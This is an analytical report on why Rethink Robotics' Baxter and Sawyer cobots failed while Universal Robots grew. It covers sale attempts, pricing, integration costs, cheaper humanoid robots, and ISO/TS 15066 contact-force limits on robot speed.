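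Crowe put Universal's total sales at more than 8,000 robots by the end of 2015, including over 3,000 that year. It therefore sold about 17,000 more in less than three years to reach 25,000. ASME reported that Universal's 2018 revenue was nearly $250 million.

### How Rethink ran out of cash

The immediate cause of the closure was fairly clearly a shortage of cash. Scott Eckert, Rethink's chief executive, told The Boston Globe that the company was short of cash because its robots had sold less well than expected, and that a deal to sell the business had fallen through.

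Paul Maeder, an early investor who sat on the board, told ASME that the board had decided to look for a buyer instead of putting in more money. He said its preferred buyer, a Chinese company, withdrew for fear of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American companies for national security risks.

Brooks gave a longer account in *Rodney Brooks*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said that several groups had looked at buying Rethink, but all of them included Chinese money, and each time bankers warned at the last minute that CFIUS would not approve. Two other buyers, which he did not name, then appeared. According to Brooks, one used heavy-handed legal tactics against the other, promised to pay more, and dropped out once Rethink had no cash left. It then bought the assets for a thirtieth of what it had offered a week earlier.

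Maeder and Brooks agree that fear of the review drove away Chinese investors, but in Maeder's account the closure came straight after the Chinese withdrawal, with no second round of bidding. Neither described the committee blocking a sale. With a little more luck, Rethink might have survived for years under a new owner, so the date it closed tells us little about the robots. But the review does not explain why a company that had raised $150 million needed a buyer so urgently. Universal had also sold itself to a foreign company, but it was profitable at the time and could wait for a good offer.

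On 25 October the HAHN Group, a German automation company that had distributed Sawyer, acquired Rethink's intellectual property. Universal Robots hired more than 20 of Rethink's former staff.

*Rethink Robotics shuts down — again* (Demaitre, 2025) describes the brand's revival and second closure. Rethink became part of United Robotics Group, which relaunched it in the United States in September 2024 with new arms and mobile robots. Julia Astrid Riemenschneider, who became chief executive that December, said the products came from a German startup and were released under Rethink's name before they were ready. Sales fell behind plan, the group's investors withdrew their money, and the new Rethink closed in 2025. Because it was selling another firm's robots, its failure adds almost no evidence about Baxter and Sawyer.

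### Why the robots sold badly

Brooks thinks Rethink sold to the wrong customers. He had wanted a very cheap robot with plastic gearboxes, for businesses that had never owned a robot arm. The design grew more expensive, and the chief executive at the time insisted on a second arm. Baxter ended up costing about $25,000, and Brooks says only factories that already had robots would consider it. Those factories were used to arms that returned to within 0.1 millimetres of the same place. Brooks told them they did not need this, because a robot could feel its way into position as a person does, but he could not persuade them. Rethink then spent years making Sawyer more repeatable, and Brooks considered the result overpriced.

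Maeder blames Baxter's design. He told ASME that customers wanted "a low-cost, simple, fast, repeatable robot", and that Baxter's springy joints made such a robot much harder to build. Correcting for the joints took expensive software, and Rethink could not replace the joints without designing a new robot. He also said Rethink had spent a lot of money on features customers cared little about, including the second arm and quick retraining.

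The dozen distributors and integrators whom Crowe interviewed also blamed the joints. They had watched potential buyers lose interest during demonstrations. Steve Leach, president of the Californian integrator Numatic Engineering, said his company signed up a month before Baxter's release and expected Rethink to refine the software and mechanics, but Rethink did not. MIT Technology Review's *The demise of Rethink Robotics shows how hard it is to make* (2018) was more sympathetic, suggesting that Rethink had been too ambitious for the technology of the time and had found too few companies willing to take a risk.

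All of these sources except the magazine agree that buyers wanted more repeatability than Rethink could offer. They disagree about whether other buyers would have accepted less. Brooks believes that businesses without robots would have bought a crude arm for $3,000, or perhaps $5,000. Rethink never sold one, so his claim remains untested. The idea is plausible because a low enough price can open a new market, as it did for the Roomba. But a cheaper arm would still have needed to do a useful job, and the customers who rejected Baxter doubted that it could.

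The accounts also conflict on Sawyer's price. Brooks gave it as $35,000, while Maeder said the robot sold for around $26,000 with accessories. ASME, citing Universal, reported that Universal's robots started closer to $50,000. Sawyer was cheaper by either figure, so a high price is a poor explanation for Rethink losing to Universal.

The $50,000 figure is doubtful, however. Universal took in about $61 million from 3,500 robots in 2015, or roughly $17,400 each. Distributors add their own margin, but they would have had to keep almost two-thirds of the final price to explain the difference. The higher figure probably includes a gripper and other equipment, so the real price gap between the two makers' robots may have been small.

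None of these sources is neutral. Brooks was defending his original idea, and Leach was selling Universal's arms by the time he spoke to Crowe. Maeder's account deserves somewhat more weight because he had backed the springy joints himself and was admitting a mistake.

### Comparing the two companies

From 2012 to 2018, Rethink Robotics and Universal Robots both sold robots for the same purpose to the same kind of factory, and both stressed safety and easy programming. Comparing them is close to a natural experiment, but they differed in many other respects, so it is hard to tell which differences explain why Universal Robots did better.

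| | Rethink Robotics | Universal Robots |
|---|---|---|
| First robot | 2012 | 2008 |
| Arms | Two (Baxter), then one (Sawyer) | One |
| Joints | Series elastic actuators | Rigid, as in conventional robots |
| Grippers and cameras | Mostly Rethink's own, hard to customise | Other firms' products, through an open system |
| Manufacturing | By outside firms | In its own factory |
| Sales channel | Distributors, with many sales to universities | Mainly distributors |
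| Reported price | $26,000 to $35,000 (Sawyer) | About $50,000, probably with equipment |
| Owner | Private investors | Teradyne from 2015 |

Neither Teradyne's backing nor the number of arms can have been the main reason Universal grew and Rethink closed. Teradyne's money and purchasing skill helped Universal grow after 2015, but Universal already had a large lead and was profitable when Teradyne bought it. Baxter's second arm was a handicap if, as Maeder said, customers preferred one arm, but Rethink still closed after releasing the single-armed Sawyer.

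The sales channel doesn't explain much of the difference either, because both companies relied on independent distributors, and at least one distributor sold for both. Numatic signed with Rethink in 2013 and sold no robots in its first 12 months. It later began selling Universal's arms, and sold one in the first week and 18 in the first year. By late 2018, it expected to finish the year with a total of more than 300.

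Numatic's experience is the best single piece of evidence in the comparison, because the seller and, roughly, the local market were the same for both robots. The evidence is imperfect, because Numatic sold Universal's arms later, when factories had heard more about cobots and its own staff had practised on Baxter. A distributor that had done well with Baxter would also have had less reason to switch, so Numatic's experience with it was probably worse than average. Even so, Baxter had much more publicity than its rival, and Leach described an "amazing amount of interest" in it. People came to see the robot and then decided against it, which suggests that the product was more at fault than the marketing.

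The effect of Universal's four-year head start is harder to judge. Østergaard told ASME that being first with a good product was hard to compete with. An early lead brings experienced integrators, a choice of grippers and existing customers a cautious buyer can call. But Universal's early sales were modest. If it sold 3,500 robots in 2015, after growth of 75 per cent, it sold about 2,000 in 2014. That would leave only about 2,500 for all the years from 2008 to 2013. Rethink's 1,000 robots in three years were not obviously worse for a company of its age. Universal's sales then grew quickly, while Rethink, even with a new robot and several more years, still could not support itself.

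That leaves the joints and the accessories as the most likely explanations, and the comparison can't show which mattered more. Cox Container, the ASME customer that still used its Sawyer, shows how the accessories could matter. Cox wanted the robot to pack empty half-gallon containers at its Alabama plant. Rethink could not supply a suitable gripper or help develop one, so Cox had a local machine shop make it. Universal's customers could more often buy what they needed from another firm. The contrast was not absolute, since Demaitre noted that gripper makers commonly listed Rethink's arms as compatible with their products.

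A comparison of two firms can't prove that any one of these differences decided the outcome. The firms also differed in management, technical support and luck, none of which appears in the table. People compare these two companies because one succeeded and the other failed, so all of the winner's choices look wise in hindsight. A stronger test would cover many cobot makers, including any that failed despite using rigid joints and open accessories. The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that a company could sell cobots profitably in the 2010s, so entering the market did not make Rethink's losses inevitable.

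### Universal Robots since 2018

Universal's later record is less impressive. The revenue figures below come from ASME for 2014 and 2018, and from The Robot Report, a trade news site, for 2021 to 2024. The 2019 and 2020 figures are calculated from The Robot Report's statement that 2021 revenue was 23 per cent above 2019 and 41 per cent above 2020.

| Year | Universal Robots' revenue |
|---|---|
| 2014 | $38 million |
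| 2018 | nearly $250 million |
| 2019 | about $253 million |
| 2020 | about $221 million |
| 2021 | $311 million |
| 2022 | $326 million |
| 2023 | $304 million |
| 2024 | $293 million |
| 2025 | about $250 million (estimate) |

The 2025 figure is an estimate because Teradyne now reports Universal together with Mobile Industrial Robots, which makes wheeled robots that carry goods around factories. Their combined revenue fell from $364.8 million in 2024 to $308.3 million in 2025, according to Teradyne's *Annual Report to Shareholders 2025* (2026). Universal accounted for 80 per cent of combined revenue in 2024 and 84 per cent in the second quarter of 2025, as Crowe reported in *Teradyne Robotics generates $75M in Q2* (2025). Applying those shares to the 2025 total gives Universal revenue of between $247 million and $259 million, about the same as in 2019.

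The robotics business also loses money. Teradyne's *Segment, Geographic and Significant Customer Information* shows pre-tax losses of $54 million in 2023, $78 million in 2024 and $99 million in 2025. The losses for 2024 and 2025 together exceed all the money investors put into Rethink. The segment's figures include mobile robots and the cost of past acquisitions, so they do not show how much Universal alone lost. Having a rich parent helped, since Teradyne as a whole earned $554 million in 2025 and could keep covering the losses. It cut about 400 robotics jobs that year. Robotics revenue improved towards the end of the year, reaching $89 million in the fourth quarter, according to Teradyne (2026).

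Teradyne attributed the weak sales of 2023 to a slowdown in industry. That can't fully explain the years since, because worldwide cobot shipments rose in 2025 while Universal's revenue fell. Universal was losing market share to competitors. In 2018 it claimed 60 per cent of the market, but its estimated revenue for 2025 was about a fifth of the world total. Teradyne lists newer Asian makers such as Techman, Doosan, Jaka and AUBO among its rivals, and says that trade restrictions have made it harder to compete in some markets.

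Universal has sold more than 110,000 cobots since 2008, far more than Rethink did. But that 17-year total is less than a sixth of what Barclays expected all makers to sell in 2025 alone. Since September 2018 Universal has averaged roughly 12,000 robots a year. If Rethink had survived and also sold that many in 2025, without taking customers from other makers, worldwide shipments would have reached about 10 per cent of the Barclays forecast instead of 8 per cent.

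## Low price: the cost of the robot and the cost of putting it to work

Rethink's robots cost less than Universal's but sold far worse. That counts against the first premise of the 2012 case, that a cheap arm would make automation affordable for small factories. But the premise could be true or false depending on whether we count only the price of the robot or also the cost of putting it to work.

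A robot's lifetime cost is its installed cost plus everything the factory later spends on repairs, software, electricity, supervision and changes to the job, minus the robot's resale or scrap value. Comparing a robot with a worker's hourly wage requires dividing this lifetime cost by the robot's hours of useful work.

### How a $3,000 robot became a $35,000 one

Brooks said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he originally aimed for a robot costing $3,000. Rethink built prototypes with plastic gearboxes, and one worked reasonably well. The robot did not have to last as long as an industrial arm, because he wanted it to be cheap enough for a firm to treat as a running expense instead of an investment.

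The engineers who wrote the control software complained that the plastic gears turned unevenly. A mechanical engineer said a metal gearbox would take six weeks, but according to Brooks it took two years. The metal gears and the second arm helped raise the price to about $25,000. When factories asked for better repeatability, Rethink chose another kind of gearbox for Sawyer and spent two more years learning to control it. Sawyer had one arm and cost about $35,000.

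Published prices differ, partly because some include installation. ASME's *A Robot for the Every-Factory* gives the same price for Baxter as Brooks does. Rethink's announcement of Sawyer, published in RoboticsTomorrow as *Rethinks New Robot* (2015), gives a base price of $29,000. *How Robots Will Redefine Competitiveness*, by Zinser, Rose and Sirkin, estimates the installed cost of Rethink's and Universal's robots.

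| Robot | Price | What the price covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxter | $22,000 | Robot without hands or pedestal | Rethink, 2012 |
| Baxter | $25,000 | Not specified | Brooks; ASME |
| Sawyer | $29,000 | Base price | Rethink, 2015 |
| Sawyer | about $26,000 | Robot with accessories | Maeder |
| Sawyer | $35,000 | Not specified | Brooks |
| Baxter or Sawyer | about $40,000 | Accessories, warranty and installation | Zinser and colleagues |
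| Universal's UR5 | $34,000 | Base price | Zinser and colleagues |
| Universal's UR5 | about $50,000 | Average installed cost | Universal, cited by Zinser and colleagues |
| UR5 and similar arms | $50,000 to $100,000 | Installation and project management | Zinser and colleagues |

ASME reported a starting price of $50,000 for Universal's robots, but that probably included installation, since it matches the UR5's average installed cost. Sawyer was about 15 per cent cheaper than a UR5 to buy and 20 per cent cheaper once installed.

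### Whether the $3,000 robot could have succeeded

Brooks argues that the robot's price determined what buyers compared it with. A firm that had never owned a robot would not have expected it to perform like an industrial arm.

Brooks had seen a low price create a market before. iRobot designed the Roomba to sell for $200, when Electrolux was charging 2,000 euros for its robot vacuum cleaner. To reach that price, he visited small Taiwanese chip companies looking for a processor that cost about 50 cents. iRobot built 70,000 Roombas for Christmas 2002 and sold them all.

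A Roomba costs almost nothing to install, because its owner puts it on the floor and presses a button. A factory arm needs a gripper, a stand and a useful task. If Baxter cost $25,000 to buy and $40,000 installed, the extras came to about $15,000. With the same extras, a $3,000 robot would have cost $18,000 installed. The price of the robot would have fallen by 88 per cent but the installed cost by only 55 per cent, and $18,000 is still too much for a small workshop to treat as a running expense.

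The $3,000 robot could therefore have succeeded only if the extras had also become much cheaper, or if buyers had set it up themselves. Brooks was aiming at firms with no experience of robots, which were the least able to do so. The plastic gears also had to be good enough for jobs that many firms wanted done.

Rethink would also have needed enormous sales. If it had kept $1,000 from each robot after manufacturing and distribution, it would have had to sell 150,000 robots, more than Universal has sold since 2008, to recover its investors' $150 million. That margin would have paid for very little help when a customer got stuck. Brooks thought $5,000 was a more realistic price, which would have eased the problem a little.

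### What integration consists of

*The State of Industrial Robotics* (Sanneman, Fourie and Shah, 2020) gives the best account of where the money goes. It draws on interviews with senior staff at four robot makers, two research institutes and three large manufacturers in Germany, France and Italy. One robot maker, which also worked as an integrator, said that robots were now inexpensive but that integration cost four to five times as much as the robot. Nine organisations are too few to give a reliable average, and none was a small factory, but their explanations are detailed.

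The end effector, such as a gripper, has to suit the part. A maker of power tools and appliances said it often had to redesign the whole workcell around a different gripper to handle a new part. The company also had trouble with parts slipping out of grippers and with soft or flexible objects.

Fixtures and feeders have to deliver each part where the robot expects it. Cameras can replace some of this equipment, but the same manufacturer had a vision system that failed when parts changed slightly. The manufacturer said a small change in the factory's lighting could also stop such a system.

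The safety assessment has to cover the gripper, the part and the task as well as the arm. Integrators were responsible for certifying the complete installation, and many companies that bought arms advertised as "safe" had not realised this was still necessary.

Rethink tried harder to eliminate programming than any other part of integration. But a carmaker told Sanneman and colleagues that some of the new easy-to-program systems had not yet sped up integration, because the arms were not robust enough for its factories.

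Links to other machines send the robot signals, for example when a door has opened or a cycle has finished. One robot maker counted between 17 and 20 communication protocols in use across the industry.

Maintenance includes repairing the robot and adapting it when its job changes. Factories often had to call the integrator back when a component broke or the line changed slightly, and several companies said there were too few integrators to meet demand. The carmaker often found it cheaper to throw away all the robots from a closed line than to reuse them, which suggests that the arm was not the main expense.

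One interview supports the case for cobots. An electronics manufacturer had stopped relying on integrators and taught its own engineers to do the work, though they were slow and made mistakes at first. The company now uses force-limited arms almost exclusively, because engineers can test ideas right beside the arms without worrying about collisions. Cobots did make integration cheaper for this company, but it was a multinational that could afford to train its own specialists.

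Zinser and colleagues break down the cost of a conventional robot, a spot welder in an American car factory. In 2014 the complete system cost $133,000 on average. The robot and its software made up a quarter of that, about $33,000, and the engineering work cost $46,000. That leaves about $54,000 for safety structures, sensors and everything else.

The same system had cost $182,000 in 2005, including $81,000 for engineering. Engineering costs had since fallen by $35,000, and the price of the robot had fallen by about 40 per cent, or roughly $22,000. Together, those savings exceed the total saving of $49,000, so the remaining items must have become more expensive, although BCG described the cost of peripheral equipment as "plunging".

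### A $25,000 arm in a $77,000 installation

*Industrial Robot Integration*, a cost guide from an engineering firm, gives price ranges for the parts of a robot installation. The example below uses the lowest price for each part and assumes a simple $5,000 gripper.

| Item | Cost | Cost with the arm at half price |
|---|---|---|
| Arm | $25,000 | $12,500 |
| Gripper | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Fixtures and part feeding | $10,000 | $10,000 |
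| Safety equipment and assessment | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Controls and links to machines | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Installation and commissioning | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Total | $77,000 | $64,500 |

The whole installation, including the arm, costs about three times as much as the arm alone, the same ratio the robotics federation used in 2013. Halving the price of the arm saves 16 per cent of the total. If the arm were free, the factory would still pay $52,000. If integration cost four to five times as much as the arm, as the robot maker told Sanneman and colleagues, the total would be $125,000 to $150,000, and halving the price of the arm would save at most 10 per cent.

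These figures come from a firm that sells integration, and some jobs need less of it. The guide puts the cheapest complete installations at $60,000, so some installations must leave out one or more of these items. Universal's average for the UR5 implies only $16,000 on top of the arm. At that figure, a half-price arm would reduce the installed cost by a third. A low list price therefore matters most for the easiest jobs, where the robot needs little besides a standard gripper and a table.

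### "Zero integration" at two factories

In its launch release, *Rethink Robotics Revolutionizes Manufacturing with Humanoid Robot*, Rethink contrasted Baxter with traditional robots, which needed further capital investment and custom software. But Cox Container, which needed Rethink's Sawyer robot only to pack empty containers, still had to have a gripper that Rethink could not supply.

Plant manager Gary Fox told ASME that a software upgrade later downloaded improperly, and that Rethink was unable to help with that either. He was still happy with the robot's performance. The gripper may not have cost much, but the plant had to arrange it, so Cox was acting as its own integrator.

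Rapid-Line, a metal fabricator in Michigan, bought two Baxters in 2015 to load and unload machine tools. Ben Robbert, one of its account managers, told ASME that the robots missed their marks and that staff spent a lot of time troubleshooting. That time is part of the robots' lifetime cost, even though nobody invoices for it. Rapid-Line sold the robots when orders fell for the light part they handled.

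Integration cost these two customers something, even for simple jobs at the kind of factory Rethink wanted to reach. Two cases are too few to show what Rethink's buyers usually paid.

### Lower prices did not bring a boom

If the price of the arm had been the main obstacle, the cheaper arm should have sold better, and falling prices should have brought a surge in sales. Sawyer was cheaper than the UR5 but sold worse. This is only moderate evidence that price wasn't the main obstacle, because Sawyer had other faults, and a discount of 15 or 20 per cent may have been too small to make up for them.

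Prices later fell across the whole market. According to Food Logistics' *Cobots Market Poised for New Growth Cycle*, Interact Analysis found that average revenue per cobot had been falling by more than 5 per cent a year. At that rate, a price drops by almost a quarter in five years. While prices were falling, growth in shipments slowed from 45 per cent in 2021 to about 14 per cent in 2024.

Manufacturers were buying less equipment of many kinds in 2023 and 2024, so sales might have been lower without the price cuts. Some of the fall in the average price came from a shift towards small Chinese arms that lift less than 5 kg, so the price of a given arm may have fallen less than the average. Even so, arms became cheaper and demand did not grow rapidly.

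Integration is a likely reason, because a price war among arm makers doesn't lower an integrator's wages. Julie Shah, who co-wrote the interview study, told a conference that the cost and skills integration requires were keeping smaller firms from adopting cobots, MIT Sloan reported.

BCG's figure of $4 an hour for a UR5 in American electronics plants applied only to routine assembly. Zinser and colleagues estimated that a "generic" robot system, flexible enough for many kinds of work, cost around $28 an hour in the same industry, more than a worker. That helps explain why electronics firms did not rush to buy robot arms.

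### What humanoid prices leave out

Several Chinese humanoids now cost much less than Baxter did. Unitree, one of the largest makers, cut the starting price of its R1 from 39,900 yuan to 29,900 yuan (about $4,350), according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). In April 2026 it launched a two-armed model starting at 26,900 yuan (about $3,900), the Guangzhou journalist Fu Beibei reported in *人形机器人万元机时代来了* (2026), an article on the arrival of humanoids priced around 10,000 yuan. Fu gave the arms' repeatability as 0.1 millimetres, the standard Brooks said factories insisted on.

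Unitree has reached Brooks's $3,000 target, adjusted for inflation since 2008, with a robot that has two arms instead of one. If small firms that have never owned a robot buy large numbers of these machines for production work, Brooks's explanation of Rethink's failure will look much stronger.

The prices of other humanoids vary enormously.

| Robot | Price | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Noetix Bumi | about $1,450 | A robot 94 cm tall, weighing 12 kg |
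| Unitree R1 | from about $4,350 | A robot that buyers can program and customise |
| 1X NEO | $20,000, or $499 a month | A household robot that relies partly on remote operators |
| Agility Digit | about $150,000 | A warehouse robot, with integration support |

*Humanoid Robot Price 2026* (Hale, 2026) gives the NEO price, and Sacra's *Humanoids need under $60K and human speed* gives the Digit price. Henrik Christensen, who in 2013 thought many simple tasks were ready for Baxter, said in January 2026 that a lot of humanoids cost $50,000 or more and still had to make business sense, according to Axios's *Why a humanoid robot isn't ready to take your job*. By August, the Shenzhen company EngineAI put the cost of a general-purpose humanoid capable of practical tasks below 100,000 yuan (about $14,500), according to TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below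 RMB100,000* (2026).

None of the cheaper prices covers the full cost of putting the robot to work. *Humanoid Robots Are Getting Cheaper* (Meyers, 2026) warned companies that managing a fleet would strain their computer systems, security and budgets. Sacra adds the costs of maintenance and human oversight, and notes that a robot working at a third of human speed can lose its whole cost advantage.

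Rapid price cuts also raise the lifetime cost for early buyers by lowering the resale value of their robots. According to Fu, engineering prototypes that had cost 300,000 to 800,000 yuan within the previous two years were reselling for 30,000 to 60,000 in May 2026. A factory that expects prices to keep falling has good reason to wait or rent. Daily rents had dropped from as much as 10,000 yuan in 2025 to between 800 and 1,500, which makes a trial cheap.

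Roland Berger's *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026) projects operating costs of $2 an hour, half of what Rethink claimed for Baxter. If that figure includes the price of the robot, a humanoid working two shifts a day for five years, about 20,000 hours, could cost no more than $40,000 in total. Over the same hours, Digit's price alone works out at $7.50 an hour. A $14,500 robot comes to 73 cents an hour, leaving $1.27 for everything else. A supervisor earning $25 an hour and watching ten robots would add $2.50 to the hourly cost of each, so the projection requires robots that need very little human attention.

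### Whether a human shape avoids integration

Humanoid makers argue that a robot shaped like a person can take over a job without any rebuilding, because factories and warehouses already suit the human body. Sankaet Pathak, chief executive of the humanoid company Foundation, said it was "a tall order" to expect a factory to retool completely, according to Sacra's *Humanoids Fit Existing Factory Workflows*. Sacra estimates that a conventional installation often takes 12 to 18 months of alterations before it saves any money.

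Rethink made a similar claim. Brooks described Baxter to Xconomy as "the first out-of-the-box humanoid", and Rethink promoted Sawyer as able to fit into work cells designed for people. In MIT Technology Review's *Rethinking the Manufacturing Robot* (2015), a spokesman named Benoit said that the springy joints let the robots use fixtures made for human hands. Rapid-Line used its Baxters to load machine tools, but they lacked a person's accuracy and missed, so being able to fit into a person's place was of little use.

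Today's humanoids can walk, which Baxter could not, and this removes some costs. Sacra's *Humanoids Enable Brownfield Retrofits* describes robots using existing aisles and stairs in buildings where fixed automation would require a redesign costing millions of dollars. A humanoid might also press a machine's buttons as a worker does, so the factory would not need to connect the two electronically. According to Sacra's *Drop-in Humanoids for Production Lines*, BMW has called its trial in Spartanburg, South Carolina, proof that a humanoid can work in an existing car plant. The trial is evidence that such work is possible, but the saving depends on how much preparation each job needs.

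Humanoids still need the other parts of integration. Axios reported that clumsy hands limit them to basic work such as carrying totes (plastic storage boxes) and sorting parts. If a hand can't pick a loose part out of a bin, the factory has to supply a fixture or a special gripper, just as it would for a robot arm. Someone still has to assess the hazards, teach the robot its job and fix it when it stops. Agility includes integration support in Digit's price, which suggests its customers need it.

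Walking may also be less useful in factories than in warehouses. Brooks told Hizook in 2012 that, in Rethink's early case studies, mobility would have been useful in only 3 per cent of factory-type tasks. He was explaining why Baxter had no mobile base, so he had a reason to favour a low number. Apptronik offers its humanoid, Apollo, in fixed and wheeled versions as well as legged ones, so it expects some customers not to need legs.

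For a job at a single bench, a humanoid should be compared with a cobot on a stand, which also needs no rebuilt factory and costs perhaps $50,000 installed. In high-volume work, the humanoid competes with specialised machines. The Robot Report put the best humanoid demonstrations of parcel sorting at around 1,000 picks an hour, against 1,300 to nearly 3,000 for specialised robots. To match them on cost per parcel, the humanoid's hourly cost, including integration, would have to be between 23 and 67 per cent lower than theirs.

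## Safety without a cage: how limits on contact force slow a robot

A robot's cost per part depends on how fast it works, and an arm that may touch people has to work slowly. The second premise of the 2012 case, that people can work within a robot's reach while it runs, therefore makes the first harder to satisfy. Engineers can build arms that meet the second premise for many jobs, but safety also depends on much besides the arm.

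### What "collaborative" means

A person and a robot may share a space while doing separate jobs, take turns at the same bench, or work on the same part at the same moment. In a talk covered by Tech Briefs (2025), Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, called a robot "collaborative" if it and a person can touch the same object at once, and "cooperative" if they can only be in the same place. A cooperative robot can keep its distance from people, which is impossible for a robot holding the other end of someone's workpiece.

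In 2016 ISO published a technical specification for this kind of work, ISO/TS 15066. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, list its four methods:

- Monitored stop: the robot stands still while a person is in its space.
- Hand guiding: the robot moves only as a person steers it.
- Speed and separation monitoring: sensors track how close people are, and the robot slows or stops as they approach.
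- Power and force limiting: the robot may touch a person, but only gently enough to stay below set limits.

Baxter relied on the last of these methods, and so do most arms sold as cobots. It is the only one that lets an arm continue its own work while someone stands close enough for it to hit them.

### A safe arm can do an unsafe job

A force-limited arm holding a blade is still dangerous, because a blade cuts with very little force. Under the 2016 specification, which covers only blunt contact, users should avoid sharp contact altogether, according to Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) in *ISO/TS 15066*. Sheet metal with a raw edge and a gripper that can pinch a finger pose the same problem, so the safety assessment has to cover the whole installation.

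The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has one part for the robot and another for its integration. When ISO revised both in 2025, it dropped the term "collaborative robot" from the integration part. According to Packaging News, only an application can now count as collaborative. Rosanne Jessop, who runs the Australian and New Zealand branch of the safety firm Pilz, told the magazine that a robot is the same machine whether it stands behind a fence or in an open space.

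The revision also incorporated the 2016 specification. The part on integration grew from 72 to 223 pages, according to Rocking Robots. The part on robots now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 version, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*.

Brooks was right in 2012 that the rules were still changing. ISO published the specification more than three years after Baxter's launch, so Rethink's first customers had to judge for themselves how hard a robot could safely hit someone.

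### From permitted force to permitted speed

The specification sets a maximum force for each region of the body. For steady pressure, the limit is 140 newtons on the hand, roughly the weight of 14 kg, and 65 newtons on the face. Kirschner and colleagues explain that the limits come from studies of when contact begins to hurt. Critics object that pain is a poor guide to how badly a collision could injure someone.

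A robot can't know in advance how hard it will hit, but it can control its speed. The specification links the two by treating the body part as a spring. When the arm strikes, its energy of motion goes into compressing the spring, and the force peaks when the spring has absorbed all of it. The energy of motion is ½μv², and the energy in a spring compressed by a force F is F²/2k. Setting these equal gives the highest permitted speed:

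v = F / √(μk)

Here F is the permitted force and k is the stiffness of the body part. The effective mass of the robot and body part, μ, is given by 1/μ = 1/m(robot) + 1/m(body). The specification defines m(robot) as half the mass of the arm's moving parts plus the full mass of the load, including the gripper.

Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, worked this out for a hand trapped against a hard surface. A trapped hand can't recoil, so it behaves as if it were infinitely heavy, and μ is simply the robot's mass. The hand's stiffness is 75,000 newtons per metre. The moving parts of Universal Robots' UR10e weigh about 30 kg, so with no load μ is 15 kg. During the first half-second of contact the specification allows 280 newtons, double the steady limit, which gives:

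v = 280 / √(15 × 75,000) = 0.26 metres a second

If the arm might keep pressing for more than half a second, the 140-newton limit applies and the permitted speed halves. The first two rows below come from Svarny and colleagues, and the others apply the same formula to heavier loads and a heavier arm.

| Arm and load | Effective mass | Permitted speed, brief contact | Permitted speed, lasting contact |
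|---|---|---|---|
| KUKA iiwa, no load | 10 kg | 0.32 m/s | 0.16 m/s |
| UR10e, no load | 15 kg | 0.26 m/s | 0.13 m/s |
| UR10e, 5 kg load | 20 kg | 0.23 m/s | 0.11 m/s |
| UR10e, 10 kg load | 25 kg | 0.20 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| KUKA Cybertech, a conventional 255 kg arm, no load | up to 128 kg | about 0.09 m/s | about 0.05 m/s |

Limits on contact force can greatly increase cycle time, the time a robot takes to do a task once. Suppose an arm carries a 10 kg part half a metre, returns empty, and spends two seconds gripping and releasing. At one metre a second, the top speed of an empty Baxter arm, the cycle takes three seconds. At the speeds permitted for a UR10e when contact is brief, it takes 6.3 seconds, so the robot handles about 570 parts an hour instead of 1,200.

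Good layout can recover much of the lost speed. A free hand weighs only 0.6 kg and moves away when struck, so the formula allows an empty UR10e to hit it at about 1.35 metres a second. If the arm could trap a hand only in the last ten centimetres of each movement, and could strike nothing but a free hand elsewhere, it would need to slow down only at the ends, and the cycle would take about 3.7 seconds. But arranging the bench to keep heads and chests out of the way adds integration work.

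### How well the formula predicts real collisions

Kirschner and colleagues measured the impact force of four commercial cobots. They ran each arm at about the speed the formula permits for a trapped hand, which should have produced a force of 280 newtons. Techman's TM5 reached 427 newtons near the middle of its working area. For impacts to a person's back, the formula usually predicted far more force than they measured, so following it would have slowed the robots unnecessarily.

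Svarny and colleagues measured 2,250 collisions and also found that the formula was too cautious in some settings, where an arm could move at up to four times the prescribed speed and stay within the force limits. The formula ignores how quickly the arm detects a collision and backs away. It also ignores the arm's posture, which changes how heavy the arm feels at the point of contact. Both groups conclude that factories need to measure forces on the actual installation.

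Ambiguous wording in the 2016 specification added to the difficulty. Modern cobots retreat as soon as they detect a collision, so even a trapped hand may be hit only briefly. Kirschner and colleagues point out that an assessor could treat this as contact with a free hand, because it is short, or with a trapped one, because the hand cannot recoil. A UR10e may move more than four times as fast under the first reading as under the second.

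Kirschner and colleagues estimated that measuring collision forces takes about 5.2 hours for three contact points and two body parts, and concluded that even a minor change to a robot's job could take up to a working day. Brooks had said that Baxter would be worth using on a task for just two hours, but it would not be if each new task first needed five hours of safety tests. The 5.2-hour estimate assumes that the engineer starts with no idea of the safe speed, and maps of an arm's measured collision forces could shorten the work. Many small factories probably skip the measurements, which saves time but leaves them unsure whether the robot meets the limits.

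### Ways to keep more of the speed

Fanuc, the Japanese robot maker, added contact sensing to stronger conventional arms. Svarny and colleagues similarly covered the KUKA Cybertech with a soft skin that detects pressure. Without the skin, the arm would not have stopped before it harmed someone. The skin also works as padding, and it lowered impact forces by about 40 per cent in collisions with a movable target. The researchers calculated that a padded UR10e could move at 0.35 metres a second instead of 0.26. Two of them worked for Blue Danube Robotics, which makes the skin, but the group published its data.

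Contact sensing lets a factory use a stronger arm near people to lift loads that most cobots can't. But the arm is still heavy, so it must move slowly wherever it could trap a hand. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that makes an arm respond to a push as if it weighed less, which would raise the permitted speed, but they tested it only in simulation. Rethink addressed the problem by putting springs in the joints.

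Speed and separation monitoring avoids the force limits. Laser scanners or cameras monitor the area, and the robot runs at full speed until someone comes near. This suits jobs where people approach the robot a few times an hour. It also lets a factory use a fast conventional arm with standard grippers.

The drawback is the space it needs. The UR10e's least restrictive safety setting lets the arm take up to one second and two metres to stop. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second would cover 1.5 metres in that time, so the arm might have to start braking while the person was still 3.5 metres away. On a stricter setting, which limits the arm to 0.75 metres a second, the same calculation gives 75 centimetres. A crowded workshop may not have 3.5 metres to spare, and a robot that brakes whenever someone walks past could be slower than a force-limited one.

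### Whether buyers wanted robots they could touch

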